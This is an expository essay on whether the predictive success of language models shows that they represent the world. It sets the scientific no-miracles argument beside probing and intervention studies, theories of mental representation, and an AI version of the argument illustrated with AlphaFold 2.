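# Does the Predictive Success of Language Models Imply That They Represent the World?

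## Prediction in language models and the no-miracles argument in science

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. They also answer questions, translate and write code well enough that many people conclude they must contain some representation of the world the text describes. This inference closely resembles the no-miracles argument in the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true, so their success is a reason to believe them. Whether the argument carries over to language models depends on what the models succeed at and on how strong the argument is for scientific theories.

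### How a language model predicts text

Before a language model can process the sentence "The cat is on the mat," a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The pieces need not mean anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The words in the cat sentence are common enough that each will usually be one token.

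A language model predicts the next token in a text. Given "The cat is on the", it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "mat", "sofa" and "senate". To compute these probabilities, it turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at the current position. This lets a model connect an "it" late in a paragraph with a cat mentioned at the start. A last step converts the final vector into probabilities.

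A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output for a particular input. Its parameters are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay the same once training has ended. General facts about cats could be stored in the parameters, but anything the model represents about this cat on this mat has to be in the activations, because the parameters were fixed before the model received the sentence.

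Training sets the parameters. They start out random, and the first predictions are no better than chance. At each position in the training text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and computes a loss, a number for how bad the prediction was. The usual loss is

loss = −ln p(actual next token, given the tokens before it).

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave "mat" 0.01. Training then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this a huge number of times.

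The loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people wrote each continuation, and the formula does not refer to cats or anything else the text describes. Suppose that, in the training text, "The cat is on the" continues with "mat" seven times in ten and with "sofa" three times in ten. A model that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, even though "mat" is the top choice of both. These frequencies depend heavily on context. If the sentence before was "The cat has jumped from the mat to the sofa", most writers will go on with "sofa", and a model can lower its loss by picking this up. It could do so by keeping track of where the cat is, or by following a cruder rule, such as favouring whichever piece of furniture the text named last.

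A model could achieve a low loss on its training text by memorization alone. Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which deep networks learned the answers to huge sets of randomly labelled data, which had no underlying principle to learn. Developers therefore measure loss on held-out data, which is text they kept out of training. The predictive success that matters for a no-miracles argument is accurate output on cases that nobody used to fit the model. One also has to state the kind of case, since a fresh sentence from a familiar website is a much easier test than a problem of an unfamiliar type. Data contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is also hard to rule out when the training set covers a good part of the internet.

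In machine learning, "prediction" covers any output that a model computes from an input, even an input from the training set, as Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) note in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* Philosophers usually use the word more strictly, for success with evidence that a theory was not built to fit.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A model trained only on next-token prediction, often called a base model, does not favor true continuations over false ones. If a text's author was wrong about where the cat was, the successful prediction repeats the mistake.

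The models that the public uses have also been fine-tuned, which means that developers continued to adjust the trained model's parameters on new data or towards a new objective. One widespread form of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several responses to the same prompt by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's parameters so that its responses score higher. Developers also use rewards that a program can compute automatically, such as whether code passes its tests.

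"Predictive success" therefore means different things for the two kinds of model. For a base model, it means low loss on held-out text, so predictions are judged against what somebody wrote. For a deployed model, it mostly means correct answers to new questions, judged against the facts or by the people who ranked the responses. Repeating a popular misconception can thus count as success for a base model but failure for an assistant. Raters may also prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, so a high reward is not quite a measure of accuracy. An argument based on success on medical questions has different premises from one based on low loss on web text, and it must account for the extra training.

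Both kinds of model can also adapt without any change to their parameters. If a prompt contains a few English sentences with French translations and then a new English sentence, a capable model will continue with the French translation. The translated sentences are called in-context examples, and the practice is called few-shot learning. Since the parameters stay fixed, whatever the model learns from the examples must be reflected in its activations.

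### Realism and the success of science

Scientific realism is, roughly, the view that our best theories give approximately true descriptions of the world, including the parts nobody can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides this view into three commitments: the world that science investigates exists independently of minds, scientific claims about it are literally true or false, and those claims amount to knowledge. Opponents reject at least one of these. Traditional instrumentalists treat theories as tools for predicting observations and deny that statements about unobservable things, taken literally, can be true or false. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is more moderate. He takes talk of electrons literally, but thinks that accepting a theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things. He calls a theory "empirically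 adequate" if all of those implications are true, and he holds that science aims only for empirical adequacy.

The no-miracles argument is the main argument realists use against both. J. J. C. Smart gave an early version in the 1960s, which *Realism, Miracles, and the Common Cause* (1982) quotes. Smart argued that if statements about electrons are only instruments for predicting what happens in cloud chambers and galvanometers, then "we must believe in a cosmic coincidence", in which the phenomena just happen to occur as though there were electrons. The argument's name comes from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Putnam's lecture from the same period, *What Is "Realism"?* (1975), argues that the positivist cannot explain why calculations about electrons, curved space-time and DNA correctly predict observations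 if none of these things exist. If they do exist, a natural explanation is that the theories are partially true accounts of how they behave. A later wording, from 1978, which Bastianelli quotes in *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*, concerns a single theory instead of science as a whole, and the two versions face different objections.

The no-miracles argument is an inference to the best explanation. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, illustrates this kind of inference with van Fraassen's example of someone who hears scratching in the wall, finds cheese missing, and infers that there is a mouse. Musgrave concludes only that if a hypothesis explains a fact, and no available competitor explains it as well, it is reasonable to believe the hypothesis, though it may still be false. He also rejects the popular alternative of accepting only that things are as if the theory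 were true, since rain explains why the streets are wet, but the claim that everything is as if it were raining doesn't explain anything.

The prediction of Neptune is the sort of success that realists have in mind. By the early nineteenth century, astronomers could not fit all the observations of Uranus to one orbit. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the explanations they considered: bad early observations, a collision with a comet, a resisting medium, a massive moon, a law of gravity that changes at great distances, and an unseen planet. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier trusted Newton's law and used the differences between Uranus's observed and calculated positions to work out the orbit of a planet that would cause them. His letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. That night Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest compared the sky with a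 new star chart and found a "star" that was not on it. This was Neptune, at a longitude of 326°57′, and Le Verrier had predicted 325°58′. A random guess around the full circle would land within a degree about once in 180 tries. Le Verrier's accuracy does not require such luck if bodies attract one another roughly as Newton's law describes.

Two details of the story complicate the lesson. First, in his calculation of June 1846, Le Verrier took the planet's distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets. The rule gave 38 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, but Neptune's average distance is about 30 times. His prediction of where to look succeeded despite this error, so success does not support every assumption equally. Many realists accept this and believe only the parts of a theory that its successes depend on. Second, Le Verrier applied the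 same method to irregularities in Mercury's orbit and predicted another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and found nothing. Newton's law, though very accurate for Neptune, was not quite accurate enough close to the Sun, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit.

Larry Laudan raised a broader objection in 1981, arguing that many successful theories of the past turned out to be about things that do not exist, which suggests that success is a poor guide to truth. Realists reply that the list is shorter if it includes only mature theories that made novel predictions, or that the parts responsible for the success usually survived in later theories. Smart argued that one famous false theory, Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, predicted planetary motions well because it yields almost the same predictions as Copernicus's theory, which is nearly true. Musgrave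 adds that this explanation works only because some of the detail of Ptolemy's system resembles the Copernican one. A false theory may therefore succeed because it shares some structure with a true one.

### The same thought about language models

A model that correctly continues "The cat is on the" after one familiar sentence has done nothing remarkable. But if it also succeeds after long, unfamiliar stories in which the cat moves several times and people move the furniture, this would seem an extraordinary coincidence unless something inside the model tracked the cat's location. This is the no-miracles argument applied to a trained network instead of a scientific theory, and philosophers have since developed a formal version of it for AI systems.

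The inference from predictive success to representation fails for an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Its builders had stored a sensible reply to anything an interrogator might type, so it could converse perfectly by looking up replies. The machine shows that success does not logically guarantee any interesting inner structure, but lookup is a poor explanation of how real models succeed. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of the sensible ones. Millière and Buckner accept that language models can regurgitate long stretches of their training text, but argue that they also blend patterns from it into new outputs. They also criticize the opposite inference, which they call the "Redescription Fallacy", that a system cannot have some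 capacity because its operations are only next-token prediction. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because its operations are only hammers striking strings.

The no-miracles argument is in some ways harder to make for language models than for physics. Newton's law comes with an interpretation, since physicists state it in terms of masses and distances, but a network's parameters do not, and it takes further argument to show that they or the activations are about anything, accurately or otherwise. The competing explanations are also stronger for language models. Musgrave could dismiss as empty the explanation that things behave as if Newton's law were true, but "the model uses regularities in which words follow which" does explain some of a model's successes, and in easy cases it is probably the right explanation. However, researchers can check the argument's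 conclusion for a language model by reading and changing its activations, and they have no comparable way to check it for the law of gravity.

It is also less clear what a successful language model would represent. Le Verrier predicted the position of a planet, while a base model predicts what people write. Most of those people knew something about the world, so a model might predict their words the way Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the planets, by sharing some structure with the truth while getting other parts of it wrong. The question about language models therefore has two parts. The first is whether a given kind of predictive success supports the claim that a model has any internal representation, rather than just a large stock of word patterns. The second is what such a representation would be of: the grammar and conventions of the text, the beliefs of the people who wrote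 it, or the things in the world that it describes.

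## What it means for a language model to represent the world

People who say that a language model represents the world may mean something quite weak or something very strong, and evidence for the weak claim often passes for evidence for the strong one. Suppose a model answers questions about where cities are, such as which country Tokyo is in. One could claim that:

1. information about the cities' locations is decodable from the model's activations;
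2. the model uses this information to produce its answers;
3. it reuses the same information across different tasks, such as naming countries, estimating distances and planning routes;
4. it also has the rules by which the domain changes, such as how a traveller's position depends on speed and direction.

Each claim includes the ones before it, and the evidence gets thinner further down the list.

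### Testing the claims on city locations

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) showed that locations can be decoded from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 on places left out of its training, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average location.

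This does not show that the model has anything like a map. The activations might record only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn from its training where each country lies and put every place in the middle of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. The probe did worse on those countries but stayed well above chance, and it tended to put them in the right direction but not at the right spot. They regard this as weak evidence that the model has a spatial code of its own.

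Probes can evidently decode some geography even from an untrained network, which is another reason to interpret their results cautiously. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe located Manhattan street intersections from a trained network's internal features with an R² of 0.988. With a network of the same design but random parameters, the R² was still about 0.5.

To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change as they should. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues did this with two smaller models. For a city such as Tokyo, they pushed the activations away from the values that a probe associated with its true coordinates. The models then became much worse at completing sentences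 like "Tokyo is located in the country of". This is evidence that the models use the information for at least one task, though damaging almost any relevant information might lower accuracy. Moving Tokyo to the coordinates of Lyon and getting the answer "France" would be stronger evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark came closer to this with dates. By fixing a single neuron at various values, they could change the decade in which the model placed a famous song, film or book.

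A model that uses locations to name countries might still use something separate to estimate distances. This matters for the no-miracles argument, because a single map used for many tasks would explain many successes at once. Gurnee and Tegmark found that cities and natural landmarks largely share a code, but that result covers different kinds of place rather than different tasks. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes small Transformers trained from scratch on seven geometric tasks. Coordinates could be decoded after training on most of these tasks, but their internal arrangement depended on the task: thread-like for distances, a two-dimensional surface for angles, and fragments for compass directions. Training on two tasks together produced more regular arrangements. A language model's training text involves a huge variety of tasks, so one might expect the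 model to develop a shared code, but results from small models only suggest this.

A model could be excellent at geography without rules of change, because cities hardly ever move. Such rules matter when something travels. If a plane flies 390 kilometres north-northwest from Lyon, a model with the relevant rule can work out that the plane is near Paris, even if no text describes such a flight. Gurnee and Tegmark say that the representations they found "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model", but they conjecture that these are ingredients of one.

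### A formal definition of a world model

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model by a state space Φ, the set of possible states of some domain, and a mapping φ, which assigns each input x a state φ(x) in Φ. For city locations, Φ could be the set of points on the Earth's surface, and the inputs could be names and descriptions. Then φ maps "Paris" and "the capital of France" to the same state and "Paris, Texas" to another. A task is consistent with the world model if the correct output y depends only on the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. Giving the distance from London is consistent with this world model, but counting the letters in the input is not, because "Paris" and "the capital of France" have the same state but different numbers of letters.

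If a model has this world model, it should carry it over when it learns a new task from a few examples. It should respect states, which means giving the same output for two inputs in the same state, and it should distinguish states, which means typically giving different outputs for inputs in different states. Vafa and colleagues measure both over many small artificial tasks. Writing m(x) for the model's output after it has learned one of these tasks, the scores are

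respect = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguish = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

Suppose each task labels every location 0 or 1 at random, and the model learns the labels from one description of each location. On other descriptions of the same locations, a model that tracks locations perfectly scores 1 for respect and 0.5 for distinguish, because two random labels agree half the time. A model that always answers 0 scores 1 for respect and 0 for distinguish. A model that tracks only countries also scores 1 for respect, but it scores 0 for distinguish on pairs of cities in the same country, such as Paris and Lyon, because it cannot tell them apart.

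The verdict therefore depends on Φ, which the researcher chooses. If the states were countries, the model that tracks only countries would pass, so we can't say whether a model has a world model without specifying which one.

This basic definition does not include rules for how states change. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) note that researchers have not agreed on what "world model" means. They adopt what they take to be the prevailing, stronger definition, on which a world model consists of internal representations that track objects, their states, and the rules by which the states change. One can add such rules to the formalism as a function τ that takes a state and an event to the next state. If a text x continues with an event e, then φ(x followed by e) = τ(φ(x), e). In the flight example, φ(x) is the plane's position at Lyon, e is the flight, and τ(φ(x), e) is a point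 near Paris.

Gupta and Pruthi doubt that even this amounts to understanding. They borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. A world model that tracks every domino can predict that a certain one will never fall, but it leaves out the best explanation, that 641 is prime. One could reply that the model's states should include primality. They answer that if any abstract fact may count as a state, the claim that a system has a world model explains less and becomes harder to refute.

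### What makes an internal state a representation

A network could meet the formal conditions without any of its states being about Paris. In the sense that matters for the no-miracles argument, a representation carries information about something, is used by the system because it carries that information, and can be accurate or inaccurate. Many machine-learning researchers use the word far more loosely. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that they call almost any causal step between a network's input and its output a representation. Philosophical theories are stricter, but they disagree about which condition makes a state a representation.

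Causal and informational theories tie representation to dependence on the world. Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more probable when there is smoke. The usual measure is mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a city is equally likely to be in any of eight countries, the entropy is 3 bits. If an activation pattern narrows this to two equally likely countries, 1 bit remains, so the pattern carries 2 bits of information about the country. On the simplest theory of this kind, a network's activations need only vary with the city's location, which a successful probe can establish. But this is too easy. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, and it does not represent the ink. Nor is it obvious how a state that merely carries information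 could be wrong. In Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so.

Structural theories require relations among internal states to mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. A network might meet the requirement if its activations for Paris were closer to those for Lyon than to those for Tokyo, and similarly for other cities. But such correspondences are very common, and they can occur without representation. Williams imagines that distances among the states of a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, which would not mean that the frog represents the asteroids.

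According to functional theories, what a state represents depends on what it does for the system that has it. In the teleosemantic version, it depends on what selection favoured the state for. Frogs snap at small dark flying things because those things have usually been flies, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is the right kind of selection, since it retains parameter settings that reduce the loss. They do not think it matters that training adjusts parameters in a calculated direction, whereas mutations are random. On this view, the activations for Tokyo represent its location if training favoured them because they track it.

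Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), on which both Williams and Yetman draw, combines these ideas. For Shea, a system must exploit a correlation or a structural correspondence, and this must explain its success at tasks that evolution, learning or its own survival has stabilized. Williams derives two tests for a structure inside a language model. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the structure's internal relations. If neurons differed slightly in colour, the pattern might match something in the environment, but it would fail this test because nothing in the brain would respond to it. The second, success relevance, requires the model to do better when the structure matches its target more closely.

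There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Williams describes experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models name capitals. At certain layers, the models added a vector that shifted their likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector in other contexts, it often changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so it cannot be the whole mechanism.

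Yetman thinks Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will consistently get lost, but still has a map. If this is right, a model's failures do not show that it lacks a representation, since it may have one and use it badly.

### Arguments for and against representations in language models

Yetman argues that representations explain what the main alternative, a look-up table of stored replies like the one in Block's imaginary machine, cannot. A model that relied on such a table should fail on unfamiliar cases. In a study by Patel and Pavlick, a text-trained model saw sixty examples pairing colour names with numerical colour codes, then had to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the experimenters shuffled the pairs at random. When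 they rotated the whole colour space, which gave every colour a new code but preserved the relations between colours, the model scored 36 percent. Memory of the codes cannot explain this result, but a grasp of how colours relate to each other can. Yetman makes a similar argument from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

Yetman looks inside the model rather than inferring representations from behaviour alone, using probes to find the information and interventions to show that it plays a causal role. The same behaviour can have different causes. A driver who reaches her children's school by a route she has never taken may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every street, or followed a rule like "take every second right turn" that happens to work in her city. We can't tell which from her arrival, and any argument from success to representation faces the same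 problem.

A look-up table is also a rather weak alternative to compare a model with. A model could assign each city to the country that texts mention most often near its name, which is neither a table of memorized answers nor a map. Yetman allows that a rule of thumb may count as representational in an environment where it works reliably. The conclusion is therefore plausible but modest, because the model might represent only a fact about word frequencies, and Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent text or the world.

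Goldstein and Levinstein go further and find strong evidence that language models represent the world. They argue that language models can meet the informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic conditions, and a further requirement that internal states interact as they do in ordinary reasoning. Their evidence comes from different systems: the Othello network for the informational and causal conditions, larger models' handling of colours and directions for the structural condition, and training in general for the teleosemantic condition. This evidence makes it likely that networks can satisfy each condition, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not identify a state in an ordinary language model that satisfies them all.

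Inferentialists object to the whole approach because, following Robert Brandom, they explain meaning by the role of sentences in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts that Tokyo is in Japan takes on a commitment that others can challenge. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that a language model takes on no commitments, so its outputs are correct or incorrect only within the practices of the people who read them. No experiment on the model could overturn this argument, because it concerns the model's position in a social practice rather than its abilities. Fenoglio also inherits an older anti-representationalist tradition, which includes Rodney Brooks's proposal to build intelligent machines without internal representations.

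Fenoglio accepts that a model's internal states have causal effects and correlate with other things, so all four claims about city locations could be true as claims about mechanism. The argument instead casts doubt on whether these states meet the requirement that a representation can be inaccurate. If only human practices set standards of accuracy, then activations that put Tokyo in the wrong place are mistaken only for people who rely on the model, much as a thermometer's wrong reading is a mistake only for people who consult it. According to teleosemantic theories, however, selection can set a standard without any social practice, since the frog is wrong about the pellet even though no other frog holds it to account. How convincing this reply is for networks depends on whether training resembles evolution closely enough. Those who want to leave the matter open can speak of a quasi-representation,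 an internal structure that would count as a representation if it were also about its target.

Other sceptical arguments concern a different sense of "represent". Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes the functional sense, in which a state contributes to a system's behaviour, from the relational sense, in which a scientific model corresponds to its target. Duede argues that neural networks represent in the relational sense only as highly idealized models do, because scientists have no good reason to match a network's units and weights to individual parts of the target. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, denies that generic networks are scientific representations at all, because scientists have no shared norms for interpreting a network's parts as features of the world. Both could be right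 even if a network contains a detailed map of the world that contributes to its output but that nobody can interpret.

### The world or the text

A language model trained only on text has never encountered a city, which is a reason to think its states are about words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, defend this view with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by undersea telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk, but when A invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, Bender and Koller think the octopus will be unable to keep up, because it cannot connect the words to anything on the islands.

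The octopus story supports two arguments, one about definitions and one about performance. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate. As *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out, a system with access only to forms then does not understand, by definition. This settles little about representation, since an internal state might track where Tokyo is without tracking anyone's intentions. The argument about performance, in Guerzhoy's version in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), predicts that complicated enough questions must eventually reveal that the octopus's understanding is shallow.

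A 2023 experiment casts doubt on this prediction. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about improvised objects, such as a bundle of cloth on a stick that someone uses to wipe up water. The stories varied what the object was for, how it was built and how people used it, and GPT-4's judgments about whether it counted as a mop closely resembled those of human subjects. This suggests that training mostly on text can be enough to answer the sort of question that Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail. It does not refute their story as told, because GPT-4 had far more text to learn from than an octopus on one cable. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the signals, as scientists do about microscopic causes they cannot see. Scientific realists think that a theory's success can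 justify belief in electrons, so they should find it hard to rule this out in principle.

Another reply is that words can refer to things their user has never encountered. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies to AI, what a name refers to depends on the history of its use and not only on what is in the speaker's mind. People today can refer to Shakespeare because a chain of speakers leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the same may hold for language models, because the text they take as input has a natural history that connects it to the world.

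If this reply works, it works for very simple systems too. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) extends it to n-gram models, which choose each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in a collection of text. Such a model can produce the word "Paris", and the word will refer to Paris even if the sentence around it is gibberish. This kind of reference does not depend on predictive success, and it is no evidence that the model represents where Paris is. The causal history of the words may explain why a model's states are about Paris. Whether those states place Paris correctly is a separate question, and predictive success could bear on that one.

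A model of text might also contain a model of the world because it helps predict the text. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that some grasp of physics would help a system predict the words in a physics textbook. Williams adds that a model of the world could help even where the text is false. A language model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography might start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth.

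Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a world model of this sort is judged by a different standard from belief. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas a false world model in a system trained only to predict text does what it should if it is simpler and fits the data better. They think fine-tuning for truthfulness can change this by making truth part of the internal states' function. Williams makes a similar point with an invented case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but most people keep writing "Warsaw" for a while. A base model that also keeps writing "Warsaw" still succeeds at its task. These arguments don't rule out that the base model represents Poland, but they imply that its success is direct evidence that it matches what people write, and evidence that it matches the world only to the extent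 that what people write is true.

A model's match with real geography is hard to separate from its match with word statistics, because those statistics themselves mirror geography. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) partly recovered the coordinates of cities even from static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers. Williams proposes to separate the two matches by intervention, using cases where they differ. Sydney is probably the city that texts mention most often with Australia, and Lagos with Nigeria, but the capitals are Canberra and Abuja. An experimenter could adjust a model's activations to fit either the true capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues altered only the match with real coordinates, not the match with word statistics. They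 also scored two base models by whether their answers were true, although training had only favoured probable answers.

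## The no-miracles argument applied to AI systems

Measuring how well a network predicts is much easier than finding out what its activations represent. If predictive success alone made accurate representation likely, we could draw conclusions about networks that nobody has interpreted. Philosophers have worked out this argument in most detail for AI systems used in science, where the thing the system should represent, such as a protein or the weather, is usually clear.

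### The argument and three objections to it

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, state the argument for an arbitrary predictive AI system A of the kind scientists use. Let S mean that A is empirically successful, which they take to involve many correct novel predictions. Let R mean that A accurately represents the target of its task, and let F be the observed relative frequency of success among such systems. Then:

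(a) P(S | R and F) is high.

(b) P(S | not-R and F) is low.

(c) Therefore, P(R | S and F) is high.

The argument includes F because (a) and (b) would not support (c) without some information about how common success is.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel claim that the argument is as good as the standard argument about scientific theories, not that it is sound. A realist who relies on the standard argument should therefore also accept that very successful AI systems contain accurate representations. Someone who finds this conclusion incredible can instead treat it as a reductio ad absurdum of the standard argument. Rowbottom et al. also reply to three objections that AI systems differ from theories in ways that would make the comparison fail.

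One difficulty is that a network consists of numbers rather than statements, so it contains nothing that could be true in the way a theory can. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel therefore replace approximate truth with accuracy, and they consider truth a special case of accuracy. A map, for example, is neither true nor false, but it can show the length of the Nile accurately or inaccurately. Realists need a notion like accuracy for scientific theories too, because many philosophers of science now think of theories as collections of models rather than sentences.

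Accuracy comes in degrees, and the argument leaves open how much of it R requires, just as realists usually leave open how close to the truth a theory must be to count as approximately true. A lenient standard makes premise (b) plausible, because a system that fails to meet it will rarely predict well, but it weakens premise (a), because a system that barely meets it may also predict badly. A strict standard makes (a) plausible but (b) doubtful, because a system could fall just short of it and still predict well.

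Another objection is that representation requires intentions, which networks lack. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that a model represents its target because scientists intend it to. Similarity is not enough, since any two things are similar in some respect and a city resembles its map without representing it. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel answer that these problems disappear if the model is about its target in certain respects, whether or not anyone intends it to be. According to causal, structural and functional theories of content, brain states are about things without anyone intending them to be, and the same theories allow network states to be about things.

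This argument shows that networks could have representations, not that any particular network does. It is also aimed at realists in particular, who tend to believe successful theories in psychology. Naturalistic accounts of representation are dominant in that field, so it is hard for realists to reject those accounts for networks. An inferentialist such as Fenoglio, who ties content to social practices, can reject them for both psychology and networks.

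The last objection is that nobody can identify a theory inside a network. But Le Verrier needed more than a theory to derive Neptune's position. He also used observations, estimates of the planets' masses, a model that treated planets as points, and mathematical approximations. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel conclude that even in astronomy, success supports the accuracy of the whole apparatus, which can be fairly accurate even if one part, such as the Titius–Bode rule, is wrong. A network's success can likewise support the accuracy of its internal machinery as a whole.

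With this reply, the argument no longer shows which parts of a network are accurate. Realists who believe only the parts of a theory that its successes depend on would want to know. If Duede is right that scientists have no good reason to match a network's individual units to parts of the target, it may be impossible to tell.

### AlphaFold 2

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel illustrate the argument with AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which indicates what the protein does. At CASP14, a round of a biennial contest that compares predictions with experimentally determined structures, AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, while the runner-up's was 2.8. AlphaFold 2's error was less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about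 1.4 ångströms, and its accuracy was close to that of experiments.

AlphaFold 2 first compares a protein's amino acid sequence with those of evolutionarily related proteins, which tend to fold in similar ways. It then computes two tables of numbers, one with information about the related sequences and one about the likely three-dimensional arrangement of the chain. A second stage turns these tables into atom positions, which it refines over several rounds. The designers also built in some geometry, including the triangle inequality, which implies that if one amino acid is 5 ångströms from a second, and the second is 5 from a third, the first and third are at most 10 ångströms apart.

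Premise (a) is easy to accept here, because a system that accurately represents how sequences relate to structures will probably predict structures well. To support (b), Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel ask us to imagine that AlphaFold 2 systematically misrepresented proteins, perhaps by violating geometrical constraints. It would then be much less likely to succeed.

But not-R also covers systems that do not represent proteins at all, and a sceptic is more likely to have these in mind. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how a deep network can look strongly instrumentalist, because it may map observations directly to predictions without representing a theory of the underlying mechanisms. A crude system like this could predict a protein's structure by finding the most similar protein of known structure and copying its shape. It would often be roughly right, since most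 proteins resemble known templates. AlphaFold 2's lead over the runner-up is some evidence that it does more than this, because its competitors could use the same public database of structures.

Emily Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* raises another problem for (b). It argues that machine-learning models in science work as highly idealized toy models, which can succeed despite not resembling their targets. How much this weakens (b) depends on how accuracy is defined. The textbook model of a pendulum ignores friction, but it correctly implies that a longer pendulum swings more slowly. If getting such relations right is enough for accuracy, a successful toy model may well be accurate. But if R requires a detailed likeness, Sullivan's view implies that success without R is common.

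AlphaFold 2 is also a favourable example. Its designers built a good deal of knowledge about evolution and geometry into it, so we have reasons besides its success to expect that it represents proteins. The argument is harder to make for systems with less built-in knowledge.

### Why the 2026 version drops aboutness

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel say that AlphaFold 2 would still perform impressively if it had popped into existence on DeepMind's servers, so they do not accept its training history as a rival explanation of its performance. This example causes a problem for their own conclusion. On teleosemantic theories, a state is about something because of what it was selected for, so an AlphaFold 2 without a history would have no states that are about anything, but it would make the same predictions.

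Aboutness therefore contributes nothing to the predictions, so whether (b) is true depends on which theory of content is right. If a suitable naturalistic theory is right, trained networks with the appropriate internal structure have representations, and (b) may be true. If Fenoglio is right and no state of a network is about anything on its own, every successful network falls under not-R. P(S | not-R and F) is then the overall rate of success, and success is no evidence for R.

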